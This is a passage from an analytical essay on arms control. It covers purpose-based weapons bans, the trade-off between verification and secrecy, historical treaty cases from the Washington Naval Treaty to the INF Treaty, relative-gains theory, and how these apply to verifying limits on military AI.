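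Riot-control agents such as tear gas are the least settled part of the ban. Article I, as reproduced by the Alva Myrdal Centre, forbids using them "as a method of warfare", but the convention doesn't define that phrase. An order that President Ford signed in 1975 allows American forces to use these agents defensively in war to save lives, for example when controlling rioting prisoners or rescuing a downed pilot. Many other governments read the ban more strictly. Stronger drugs that knock people out are also disputed. According to the U.S. State Department, disagreement over how to identify such incapacitants was already holding up chemical and biological weapons talks in the 1970s. In 2002 Russian forces pumped one into a Moscow theatre to end a hostage crisis, and more than a hundred hostages died. Russia could call this law enforcement, which the convention permits. A ban defined by purpose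 is weakest when the same people might use the same substance for both permitted and forbidden purposes, and both involve subduing people.

### The same rule without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 used a test of this kind first. According to the U.S. government's analysis of the chemical treaty, the earlier convention bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The rule applies to agents of any origin, so genetic engineering did not make it obsolete.

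The negotiators left out inspectors because the Soviet Union would not have accepted them. The United States also thought the Soviets would gain little by cheating, since President Nixon had already decided to give up American biological weapons.

The Soviet government disagreed about the benefit of biological weapons, and it ran much of its secret programme through Biopreparat, an officially civilian organisation that worked on medicines and vaccines. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat, and no foreign inspector had the right to enter the plant to check. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

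The definition was sound. No medical purpose could have justified what the Soviet Union was making, and everyone would have agreed if they had seen it. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that no treaty might have been better than one so easy to break. That seems doubtful for the United States, which had chosen to disarm anyway, but the objection would be serious for a state that gave up weapons it valued because a rival had promised to do the same.

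Biological weapons would have been harder to inspect for than chemical weapons. Medical research and weapons research use the same microbes and equipment, and microbes multiply, so a small, justifiable sample can become a stockpile fairly quickly. Negotiations over an inspection system collapsed in the early 2000s, partly because suitable equipment had spread almost everywhere. SIPRI (2026) proposes using AI to strengthen laboratory oversight, export controls and reporting. This might help identify suspicious activity, but it would not give anyone the right to enter a site.

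Research with a peaceful purpose can also produce dangerous results. Harris (2019), in *Dual-Use Threats*, describes Australian researchers who were looking for a contraceptive to control mice and unexpectedly produced a lethal mousepox virus. Their 2001 paper, which anyone could read, showed how someone might make a new and highly virulent pathogen. A ban defined by purpose did not apply to their work because they had no hostile purpose.

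### A ban by purpose for AI

A similar rule for AI might forbid states from developing or holding any software intended to select and attack people without a human decision. Like the definitions diplomats have tried, it would not need to define AI, and it would cover whatever methods replace today's neural networks.

The second half of the chemical test, which concerns quantity, is hard to apply to software. Tonnes of sarin are evidence of a weapons programme because nobody needs that much to test masks. The number of copies of a program an army holds is not similar evidence, because an army with one copy of a targeting program for research can put it on ten thousand drones in an afternoon, at almost no cost. Microbes can also be multiplied from a small stock, but that takes fermenters and time.

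Inspectors would therefore have to infer intent from other evidence, such as training data. Training a model on thermal images of soldiers in trenches suggests a banned use, but rescue services also train models to find people by their heat, and an army might train one to avoid shooting people. The same detector can be used to target people or to protect them, depending on a few lines of code that determine what the system does when it finds someone.

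A better clue is integration, or how the software connects to the rest of the system. A person may still decide whether to fire if the software's output goes to a screen, but not if the output fires the weapon directly. This test is the closest match to the convention's rule on specially designed munitions, since a drone with a warhead and no means of receiving orders has fewer innocent explanations than a piece of code. The evidence is still imperfect, because many guided missiles also receive no orders after launch, when a person has already chosen the target.

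Doctrine is the remaining source of evidence about intended use. Manuals, training courses and large exercises show how an army expects to fight, and it is expensive to train thousands of soldiers in one method while secretly planning to use another. But a secret method that uses autonomous weapons might need very little training, because the appeal of these weapons is that they need fewer people.

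A ban by purpose can still be useful. Governments could adopt one as a general rule and attach checks to the few things they can count, such as launchers, armed drones or warships, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules direct inspectors to particular chemicals. Without such checks, the ban would resemble the Biological Weapons Convention and would suit only limits where a state could tolerate discovering years later that its rival had cheated.

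The Geneva expert group has so far described weapons by what they can do rather than by their purpose. This spares inspectors from judging intent, but states that want to keep their automatic ship guns will need exceptions, and exceptions for particular uses would again require judging a weapon's purpose.

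## Verification and the secrets that inspection exposes

A government could settle doubts about its weapons by letting its rival inspect them. States rarely do this, and Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this reluctance is the main obstacle to arms control.

A state can make its arming visible whenever it likes. If an arms control deal let inspectors go anywhere at any time, they would catch cheating at once, and the victim could respond as well as it could have without the deal. Both sides would also save the cost of the weapons. Most theories of arms races nonetheless assume that states can't see each other arming, so each fears that the other will cheat. That fear explains arms races only if something else stops states from admitting inspectors.

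Coe and Vaynman argue that inspection thorough enough to catch cheating may also expose secrets that an adversary can exploit. They call this the transparency-security trade-off. For example, someone who searches a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base.

### A model of arming and detection

The model has two states, A and B, which divide something worth 1 in each period, such as territory or influence. B may arm, and A tries to find out whether it has. In each period, A either offers B a share or takes costly action, such as invading, imposing sanctions or building up its own arms. B decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer, and then secretly decides whether to spend money on arming. If the attempt succeeds, A learns of it, because B wants to use its new strength in bargaining. If it fails, A might not notice that B tried.

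Without a deal, B arms and keeps inspectors out. A already assumes that B is arming, so the secrecy doesn't hide that. The online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* explains that B stays closed because openness would weaken it in a conflict, and A would then offer it less. A either tolerates the arming or fights, whichever leaves it better off.

In a deal, A gives B a larger share for as long as it sees no sign of arming. If A relies only on its own intelligence, with no inspectors, a deal is possible when

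δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλΔ

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Weight a state puts on the next period relative to the current one | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that one period of arming succeeds | 0.2 |
| k | What one period of arming costs B | 0.2 |
| τ | Chance that A detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded | To be found |
| S | Surplus: what the two states together gain from having a deal (unrelated to the sucker's payoff in the earlier game) | About 0.71 |
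| Δ | What B gains from successful arming, over and above its value if the deal ends | 3 or 4 |

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, which equals the expected gain from arming minus its cost. The left-hand side is the surplus multiplied by the chance that cheating ends the deal, either because B succeeds in arming and reveals its new weapons or because B fails and A catches it.

To derive the condition, let V be what B gets if the deal ends. A can offer B at most V + S, because anything more would leave A worse off than having no deal. Compliance is then worth δ(V + S) to B from the next period on. Cheating costs k now and brings V + Δ if the attempt succeeds. If it fails, B drops to V when A notices and keeps V + S when A doesn't. Cheating is therefore worth

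−k + δ[λ(V + Δ) + (1 − λ)(V + (1 − τ)S)]

Compliance must be worth at least as much. The terms in V cancel, which leaves the condition above.

In the example, suppose A would tolerate B's arming if there were no deal. The surplus is then the money B would have spent. B pays k in the first period and keeps paying until it succeeds, so the expected total is k / (1 − δ(1 − λ)) = 0.2 / 0.28, or about 0.71. If Δ is 3, the right-hand side is 0.34 and the left-hand side is about 0.64 × (0.2 + 0.8τ), so A needs at least a 0.41 chance of detecting an attempt in each period. If Δ is 4, it needs at least 0.76.

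Detection never has to be perfect. In the example, the whole dispute is worth 1 / (1 − δ) = 10, and a state that could win nearly all of that by arming already does well without a deal. This keeps Δ below about 4.3, and even at that limit a τ of 0.86 is enough.

One argument against complete bans is that they can require more monitoring than partial limits. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden warheads matter much less to a state that already faces a hundred. A complete ban gives both sides an obvious line to observe, but it can also make a small amount of cheating more valuable.

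### The ceiling on openness

Suppose A's own intelligence gives it only a 0.3 chance of detection. B has to admit inspectors, and the deal must now be safe as well as transparent. A has to prefer the deal to attacking with what the inspectors have learned. B has to prefer it to expelling them and arming openly. The deal can satisfy both only if

1 + δW − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1 / (1 − δ)

Here W is what A expects from a conflict while B is open to inspection, N is what B expects once it has armed, and V is again what B gets without a deal. If N is 7 and V is 4, then Δ is 3, and A would rather attack once W exceeds about 5.6.

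Since W rises as inspectors see more, this condition limits how much B can let them see. Suppose inspectors can reach a 0.6 chance of catching B while learning little of military use, but doing better would require visits to air bases, which would push W over the limit. With Δ at 3, a deal is possible at any chance of detection between 0.41 and 0.6. With Δ at 4, A needs a chance of at least 0.76 and B can't safely allow more than 0.6, so no deal is possible, even though both states would prefer one and neither has misunderstood the other.

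The gap between the two requirements depends partly on what else inspectors would find nearby. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material with a ban on turning it into bombs. Producing the material takes a few large plants and a long time. Turning it into a bomb takes a small team, which can pass off its tests as work on ordinary explosives at any of a number of military bases, so verifying the second ban would require inspectors in far more sensitive places. Coe and Vaynman use this difference to explain why the nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

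### Iraq, 1990 to 2003

In Coe and Vaynman's account, the failure of inspections in Iraq contributed to the war of 2003. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and had come close to building a nuclear one. It dismantled these programmes after the war but kept the people who could restart them, so rearming would probably have been quick and very valuable. The United States could not rely on its intelligence to detect rearmament, since Iraq had concealed most of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

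Inspectors therefore needed to see nearly everything, including Saddam's palaces and the Special Security Office, which hid the weapons programmes but also guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to have him overthrown at the time, and the CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Coe and Vaynman draw here on Gregory Koblentz's study of captured recordings, in which Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites like the palaces and the Security Office. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, but Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

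The evidence that inspections threatened Saddam is strong. Coe and Vaynman's claim that the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off is harder to accept. They assume that Washington mainly wanted to end the weapons programmes, but a government that also wanted Saddam gone might have invaded even with proof that he had disarmed. To show that enough inspection was possible, Coe and Vaynman cite the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country thoroughly at modest cost. But that group worked after the invasion, when inspections could no longer threaten the regime because it had already fallen.

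### Armies and air forces between the wars

In the 1920s and 1930s, governments limited large warships, which spies could see under construction, but never agreed on limits for armies and air forces. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and factories that made civil aircraft could switch to bombers. Intrusive inspection could have dealt with these problems. Britain and France thought that Allied supervision of Germany had worked, although at least one German firm had evaded it.

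Britain refused to accept such inspection at home because its stocks of war material had run down. The Admiralty wrote in 1932 that these dangerously low levels were acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know about them. Ministers worried most about France, which was counting on a British guarantee against German attack and might see that Britain couldn't honour it. The United States had a similar worry about Japan and the defences of the Philippines.

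The British papers are good evidence because ministers were speaking privately and had no reason to invent an embarrassing excuse. But the model is about a rival that uses what it learns to attack or win an arms race, whereas France was a friend and the danger was that it would lose confidence in Britain. A secret can therefore block a deal even when nobody plans to exploit it militarily.

Coe and Vaynman also found little evidence that governments had chosen to limit warships because they were offensive weapons. Delegates discussed the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons, but each state tended to describe the weapons it relied on most as defensive.

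### Missiles in the Cold War

The Americans and Soviets failed to freeze their missile forces in 1964 but signed the first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement, SALT I, in 1972. American officials publicly demanded inspections for the freeze but privately concluded that inspecting production plants would give away too much about their own warheads. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success to spy satellites, which let each side check the other without visiting. The limits also changed to fit what satellites could photograph, so SALT I capped silos and submarines instead of the missiles inside them.

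In later work, Vaynman and Volpe doubt that better satellites were the cause and emphasise distinguishability, since by then missiles no longer looked like space rockets. Either change would have raised τ without inspectors, so both explanations fit the model. A third explanation, which does not require the model, is that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States.

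The talks that led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 are a better test, because the same two governments negotiated over the same missiles twice. The missiles' launchers could move at night, so satellites weren't enough to verify compliance. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the Americans proposed inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviets refused, believing that inspectors would study their other weapons. The rule would also have let the Soviets inspect any American site, even a breakfast cereal factory, so critics nicknamed it the "Fruit Loops" proposal. American agencies then realised that Soviet inspectors could have examined stealth technology and radar.

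In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, negotiators found a narrower check. One Soviet factory made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. Their first stages were identical, but their second stages had different dimensions. American engineers developed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that could measure the second stage through the closed canister. Inspectors could learn whether a banned missile was leaving and very little else. Both sides knew some violations might escape notice, but they judged the chance of detection high enough.

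The Soviet leadership had also changed its mind about the danger of inspections, so the scanner is only part of the explanation. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986 about inspections of conventional forces, the head of the General Staff objected that foreigners would "see all that shame", meaning the poor condition of Soviet divisions in Europe. The political leaders overruled him because they had decided that the armed forces were mostly protecting themselves from embarrassment. By April 1987 Gorbachev was proposing highly intrusive verification himself. The Soviet Union was willing to accept more openness partly because political leaders, rather than the military, were now deciding which secrets were dangerous to reveal.

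### How much the trade-off explains

Coe and Vaynman report that the arms races in their three settings, which include the Cold War, account for almost 40 percent of the world's inflation-adjusted military spending over the past two centuries. The figure shows that these cases were large. It doesn't measure how often the trade-off made negotiations fail, or how much arming it caused, since much of the money went to forces that nobody had proposed to limit.

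An older school of thought blames domestic politics. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to argue that instruments can't determine how much uncertainty a government should accept. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests and Washington wanted seven, but neither number came from a seismologist. Opponents of a ban also argued that a state could muffle an explosion in a huge underground cavity. The effect was real, but they chose the assumptions that made it look easiest to exploit. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

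Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks and doves mostly disagree about how likely cheating is and how much it would matter. If inspection exposed no secrets, a government could give its hawks as much inspection as they asked for. This works for hawks who would accept a treaty they could trust, but not for those who want no treaty and can always ask for one more inspection. Coe and Vaynman themselves report that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have found unsafe, because it expected the Soviets to refuse and take the blame.

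Officials described the trade-off between verification and secrecy in private as well as in public. In 1951 a secret CIA estimate concluded that stricter inspection would leave the Soviets less room to hide weapons but expose more American secrets. In 1984 the Joint Chiefs, the State Department and the intelligence agencies opposed a Pentagon proposal for unimpeded inspections under a chemical weapons treaty, because it would have opened unrelated American facilities to the Soviets. These papers were not written for the public, so they are hard to dismiss as excuses. The secrets were real, and domestic politics influenced how much risk of exposing them a government would accept.

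### What outsiders can see of military AI

Rivals can observe some military AI without permission. Satellites can photograph large data centres and their power supplies, and outsiders can watch some field tests and exercises and examine captured drones. But Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that spying can show only the broad outline of a country's AI work and won't provide reliable access to what its computers are doing. Outsiders can also test a chatbot that anyone may use, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that such checks miss systems that aren't public, such as those that carry out cyber attacks.

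To learn more, inspectors would need the software's code, logs and weights (the numbers a model learns in training that determine its behaviour). These are among the most damaging things to show a rival, because anyone who copies the weights has the model, and an enemy could learn from a targeting system's logs how to avoid being targeted.

A state might give inspectors full access to its military AI, secrets included, and still fail to reassure its rival. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which inspectors could measure. Inspectors can't tell from a model's weights and code whether it will escalate a conflict or obey a launch order that it was told to refuse. Coe and Vaynman's assumption that a state can always raise the chance of detection as high as necessary by opening up further may therefore not hold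 for software.

Fast arming is another problem, because the model assumes that arming takes many periods, which gives A time to catch B before B succeeds. An army that removes human operators from a fleet of drones through a software update may finish before anyone can respond. If λ is 0.9 in the example, with k and δ unchanged, S shrinks to about 0.22, and even certain detection supports a deal only if Δ is below about 0.5. Above that threshold, better inspection can't save the deal, and states would have to make the switch to autonomy slower or less valuable.

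The comparison with fissile material suggests that limits on training very large models would be easier to check than limits on adapting them for weapons. Training such a model resembles enriching uranium, since both take large facilities and a great deal of electricity. Adapting an existing model to pick targets is more like the work on the bomb itself, a small job that an army can do on its own bases. Harack and colleagues similarly judge that states can't yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after about five years of serious effort. For AI weapons, they rate verifiability as "very limited" today and only "limited" after the same five years.

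### Checks designed to protect secrets

Several recent proposals aim to let states inspect computing without exposing its secrets, as the X-ray scanner did for missiles. In the scheme that Harack and colleagues describe, a data centre produces cryptographic commitments as it works, which are short codes that can later prove a file is the original without revealing its contents. The operator then submits the file to a neutral data centre that the two states have built and secured together. The rival's secret tests run there on the operator's secret data, and only the verdict leaves the facility.

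If this worked perfectly, it would remove the trade-off, because A could detect cheating without learning anything that raised W. Coe and Vaynman discuss an older version of the idea, in which a third party inspects everything and reports only whether a state has complied. This fails if either side suspects the third party of bias or thinks the other side has infiltrated it, as the United States reportedly infiltrated the UN inspectors in Iraq. A neutral data centre would face the same suspicion, because each state would need to believe that its rival hadn't tampered with the chips or broken into the building.

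Other proposals depend more on people or on future technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programmes and interviews as likely to be effective. The Iraqi case partly supports this, since a defector revealed what inspectors had missed, but Iraqi security officials also knew secrets that could have got Saddam killed. The paper also suggests that, if the technology develops favourably, an AI system both sides trust could examine models and report only the result.

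States could also limit both military and civilian work, which would remove the need to tell them apart. Coe and Vaynman note that governments between the world wars could have banned all military and civilian motor vehicles and checked compliance without inspectors, but only at a huge cost to their economies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a less drastic version, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training, whatever its purpose, and track AI chips to check compliance. Existing, safe applications would stay available.

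Daley is less optimistic about technical solutions. He considers an agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. Monitors who checked chip use and network traffic could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do national-security work. Better analysis would help them catch undeclared runs, but also work out secrets from harmless-looking records, including those stored for years. A state that expects this will release less data, which leaves more doubt about compliance and leads its rival to demand more access. Daley points to recent methods that reduce leaks in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that they would work across a whole agreement against a determined government.

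These schemes could probably ease the trade-off for large-scale training, where the equipment is hard to hide and inspectors may only need to check whether a run exceeded an agreed size. They would help much less with limits on weapons. The scanner worked because the two missiles differed in a dimension that the Soviets could safely reveal. A drone that waits for an operator and one that doesn't may differ only in their software, which the army wants to hide. AMC Insights (2026), from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, finds that lighter measures such as monitoring requirements would transfer to AI more easily than intrusive inspections, but by Coe and Vaynman's logic, light checks are enough only when a state would gain little by cheating.

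American and Chinese researchers have started working together on verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses checks based on oversight, mathematical proof and infrastructure, and acknowledges that some are much closer to being usable than others. The two governments have moved more cautiously. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Neither has explained how the pledge by Trump and Xi to keep humans in charge will work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. For now each side must rely on its own intelligence, which will seldom show whether an officer approved a strike. The pledge is therefore most likely to hold where breaking it would bring little advantage.

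## Relative gains and states that expect to catch up

Even a limit that both sides could verify perfectly might fail, because a state may refuse a deal that would benefit it if the deal would benefit its rival more. No authority above states can stop the rival from later using its extra wealth or strength against that state, so a government may care about relative gains, meaning its own gains compared with its rival's.

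### Grieco's formula

Joseph Grieco put this argument in its best-known form in a 1988 article, *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*. He argued that states care less about getting as much as they can than about not slipping behind. His formula for what a deal is worth to a state is

U = V − k(W − V)

Suppose a state values a deal at V − k(W − V), where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is the weight it puts on the difference. Let V be 3 and W be 5. If k is 0.5, the deal is worth 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 2, and the state accepts. If k is 2, the deal is worth 3 − 2 × 2 = −1, and the state refuses it, even though it would have made the state richer or safer. The break-even value of k is V / (W − V), which is 1.5 in this example.

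The gap matters less if states can transfer some of the gains. If the partner gives up 0.2 to the other state, the figures become 3.2 and 4.8, and the deal is worth 0 even to a state with k = 2. If they split the total equally, at 4 each, there is no gap and k no longer affects the deal's value. Relative gains therefore block agreement mainly when states can't find a way to even out the gains. States can't easily hand over part of a military advantage, but they can concede something else.

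In *Neo-institutional realism*, Lieshout (1992) objects that Grieco leaves out what happens without a deal. A state may hate that an ally gains more from an alliance, but it will still join if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. The same applies to arms races. Suppose that without a deal the state would lose 1 and its rival would gain 1. With k = 2, the race is worth −1 − 2 × 2 = −5, so the state should take the deal, which is worth −1. Lieshout also points out that Grieco's formula is less strict than his prose, in which states refuse whenever a partner gains more. If the state gains 25, its partner gains 60 and k is 0.7, the formula gives 0.5, so the state accepts.

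### When the gap matters

A bigger problem is that nobody knows k. One could explain any refusal after the event by supposing that k was high.

Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) derives states' concern for relative gains from the constraints they face, instead of assuming it. The important constraint is how much a state would lose by using force. Suppose a deal gives a state 3, but its partner's larger gain would later let the partner seize something worth 4 from it. If the partner would lose 1 by fighting, it will attack, and the deal is worth 3 − 4 = −1 to the state. If it would lose 5, it won't attack, and the deal is worth the full 3. The gap in gains is the same in both cases, but it is dangerous only when the partner would lose little by fighting.

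War between nuclear powers would be enormously destructive, so on this view they should not worry much about who gains more. But they may think that a limited war, over Taiwan for example, would do much less damage. Some technologies could also make attacking less dangerous for the attacker. If software made it easy to find an enemy's missile submarines, a small lead in that software would matter a great deal.

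Duncan Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) argues that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but matter much less when there are more than two. In a simplified example, a state with k = 2 compares its gain with the average gain of all the others. With a single partner, a deal that gives the state 3 and the partner 5 is worth −1, as before. If there is also a bystander that gains nothing, the average falls to 2.5 and the deal is worth 3 − 2 × (2.5 − 3) = 4, because the state's lead over the bystander more than offsets its loss of ground to the partner.

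Grieco later complained that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and Snidal offered a further proof that his result didn't depend on them (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*). The dispute probably matters little for military AI, because the United States and China mostly watch each other, and Snidal agrees with Grieco about rivalries between two states.

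### Freezing a follower, or giving up a lead

A rising state and a leading state have different reasons to worry about relative gains. The rising state fears a limit that would freeze it below its rival. The leader fears one that would let the rival draw level. Imagine a leader with 100 missiles and a rival with 60 that expects to have 100 in ten years:

| Proposed limit | The leader | The rising state |
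|---|---|---|
| Freeze both at current numbers | Keeps its lead permanently | Gives up the equality it expected |
| Cap both at 100 | Keeps its missiles but loses its lead in time | Gives up only the chance to overtake |
| Cap both at 60 | Scraps 40 missiles and its lead | Gets equality at once |

Whatever satisfies the rising state tends to upset the leading state, and vice versa. A deal is most likely when the rising state doubts that it will catch up, or when the leading state doubts that it can stay ahead.

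A leading state that is confident of keeping its lead can wait before agreeing to limits. In June 1955 John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet economy could not keep matching American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Dulles was holding out for better terms, not acting on a fear that a deal would make the Soviets dangerous. Outside observers find these motives hard to tell apart, and critics of Grieco suspect that many refusals attributed to such fear are really attempts to get better terms.

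### The Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the best case for studying these problems because Japan, a proud and rising power, accepted a lower legal limit on its capital ships than Britain and the United States.

After the First World War, the United States was carrying out the largest naval programme in its history, Japan had voted to build eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, and Britain was struggling to keep up. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing to stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years, scrap many existing ones, and fix the American, British and Japanese fleets at a ratio of 5:5:3. According to a history published by the U.S. Naval Institute, President Harding planned to threaten any country that refused with a naval race.

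Japan's navy wanted 70 percent of American strength because it had calculated that this was the least it needed to win a war close to home, in the western Pacific. As 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021) explains, the American navy had made roughly the same calculation and so wanted to limit Japan to 60 percent. The two navies had no common interest on this point, since any ratio that let one expect to win made the other expect to lose.

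The chief Japanese delegate, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, accepted 60 percent over the protests of his own officers because he thought good relations with America and sound public finances mattered more. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* quotes him as saying that avoiding war with America by diplomacy was "the essence of national defense". The prime minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, wanted to spend the money on infrastructure and education instead. Katō compared 60 percent with what Japan would have after an arms race with a much richer country, a comparison Lieshout thinks Grieco neglects.

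In return, Katō also got Article XIX, in which the United States, Britain and Japan promised not to build new bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. Hawaii was exempt, but Guam and the Philippines were not, so an American fleet sailing to fight Japan would have had no strong base in the western Pacific. Hughes agreed because he doubted that Congress would ever pay for such bases. He therefore gave up little, but the promise was valuable to Katō and helped compensate Japan without changing the ratio. Britain accepted equality with the United States because it expected to come third in an open race.

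The treaty text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), gives these totals, in tons:

| | Capital ships | Aircraft carriers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns above 16 inches. Other warships could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns above 8 inches, but a navy could build as many of them as it liked.

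Navies scrapped ships as the treaty required, and governments cut their naval budgets. Competition then moved to ships whose numbers the treaty had not limited, especially cruisers. A conference on these failed at Geneva in 1927. Another, in London in 1930, gave Japan nearly 70 percent in smaller warships overall but little more than 60 percent in heavy cruisers. The United States agreed to finish its own heavy cruisers slowly, which would leave Japan with about 72 percent in 1935 and a shrinking share after that. This compromise got the London treaty signed, but Japan's position would start to worsen just as the next conference met.

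Some naval officers in both countries believed their side had lost. Vice Admiral Katō Kanji, who led the Japanese opponents, swore that war with America had begun on the day Japan accepted the 60 percent ratio. Retired American officers complained that the ban on fortifications had crippled the defence of the Philippines. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922) reprints an American critic's view that the quarrel over the ratio was "a cloud of dust" hiding what Japan was really after. They can't all have been right about which side came out ahead, but critics on each side gave most weight to what their own country had given up.

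On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the treaty required. Its official reasons, according to Papers Past's *Naval Treaty Denounced*, were that new ships and aircraft had made the ratio unsafe, and that an inferior ratio hurt national prestige and would cause permanent discontent. Japan wanted the same upper limit for every country and offered to scrap half its navy to get it. Hull, by then the American secretary of state, answered that his country stood for equality of security, not of armaments. The Japanese delegates walked out of the London talks in January 1936, after six weeks.

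Relative gains explain part of this. A common limit would have given Japan superiority in its own waters, because the American navy had two oceans to cover and Japan's had one. Many Japanese officers had also hoped to come close to equality without breaking the treaty, because the United States had not built all the ships it was allowed. Roosevelt's building programme ended that hope. But Japan could not win an open race in 1934 any more than in 1922, and several of its leaders knew it. By 1934, however, different people were making the decision. Opponents of the treaty had taken over the navy, Japan had invaded Manchuria, and politicians who resisted the armed services were in physical danger. A gunman shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi soon after he had pushed the 1930 treaty through, and rebel soldiers murdered Takahashi in February 1936. Accepting a smaller share can therefore be in a state's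 interest and still give domestic opponents of the treaty a simple argument against it.

### China's refusal to join nuclear limits

China now makes a complaint similar to Japan's, about a much larger gap. In October 2026, responding to President Trump's remark that he was consulting China and Russia about denuclearisation, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that China's nuclear forces were not remotely on the scale of American and Russian ones. She said that the United States had a special and prior duty to disarm, and that asking China to join disarmament talks at this stage was unfair, unreasonable and impossible (Sputnik's *特朗普称正与中俄磋商无核化问题，中国外交部回应* (2026)).

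SIPRI's estimates for January 2026 support her point about scale. They give China about 620 warheads, the United States 5,042 and Russia 5,420, as reported in Vesti.az's *Китай отверг предложение об участии в трехстороннем ядерном разоружении* (2026). A freeze today would leave China with about 12 percent of the American total, whereas Japan's admirals thought 60 percent of American naval strength was humiliating. An equal limit would instead create a problem for the leading states, because the United States and Russia would have to scrap most of their warheads or accept China building thousands more.

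The gap may not be China's only reason. A government that simply wanted more warheads would say the same thing. The words "at this stage" imply that China might join once the gap is smaller, but they don't commit it to any number. An offer of deep American and Russian cuts, with room for China to grow, would be a better test. If China refused that too, its objection about the gap would look like an excuse.

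China is open to some talks. Dominican Republic Post's *Why is China resisting a nuclear treaty with the US and Russia?* (2026) describes plans for the first meeting of the three powers, and Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that the subject is reducing nuclear risks. Measures such as warning each other of missile tests don't fix each state's share of weapons, so a smaller power can accept them without agreeing to stay behind.

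### Arms control between states that want different things

In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer assumes that governments negotiate to gain an advantage, and asks how two of them could sign the same treaty for that reason. One side may be tricked, or its leader may be so weak at home that he needs a deal. Each side may also gain a different advantage, as with the ship ratio and the limits on bases in the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty. Or the two may disagree about the future, so that each expects the same terms to work in its favour.

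His main example is the 1972 treaty limiting anti-missile defences. Melvin Laird, the US defence secretary, believed that American electronics would eventually produce far better defences than the Soviets could build, and he wanted to deploy them at a dozen sites. Congress would probably pay for only two, so he supported strict limits that would hold the Soviets to what Congress allowed the Americans. When Congress seemed willing to fund more, his department proposed allowing four American sites and one Soviet site. The final treaty allowed each side two, but it also permitted research and some testing and let either side withdraw. Officials who thought missile defence dangerous got a limit, while those who wanted an American lead could keep developing the technology for later use. A state that is ahead can therefore accept a limit on its best technology if it couldn't have exploited its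 lead soon anyway.

Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, draws a much gloomier conclusion from rivals' different aims. He argues that the United States wants to preserve the existing international order, while China and Russia want to replace it and are building up their militaries to do so. He concludes that they have no interest in "stability" as Americans understand it, and quotes the strategist Colin Gray's remark that arms control works best when it is needed least. Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, still favours talking to rivals but warns against expecting the talks to produce a treaty.

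His historical evidence is weaker than his reasoning. He points out that the Soviets' greatest build-up of large offensive missiles came after the 1972 treaty. That counts against some Americans' hope that the treaty would make such missiles pointless, but the treaty limited defences, and the Soviets accepted low limits on those. Maurer's account is also evidence against the idea that a treaty needs shared aims, since even the American officials who supported this one disagreed about its purpose. A government that wants to overturn the international order can still want to avoid a nuclear accident, or to save money on a weapon that its rival would only match.

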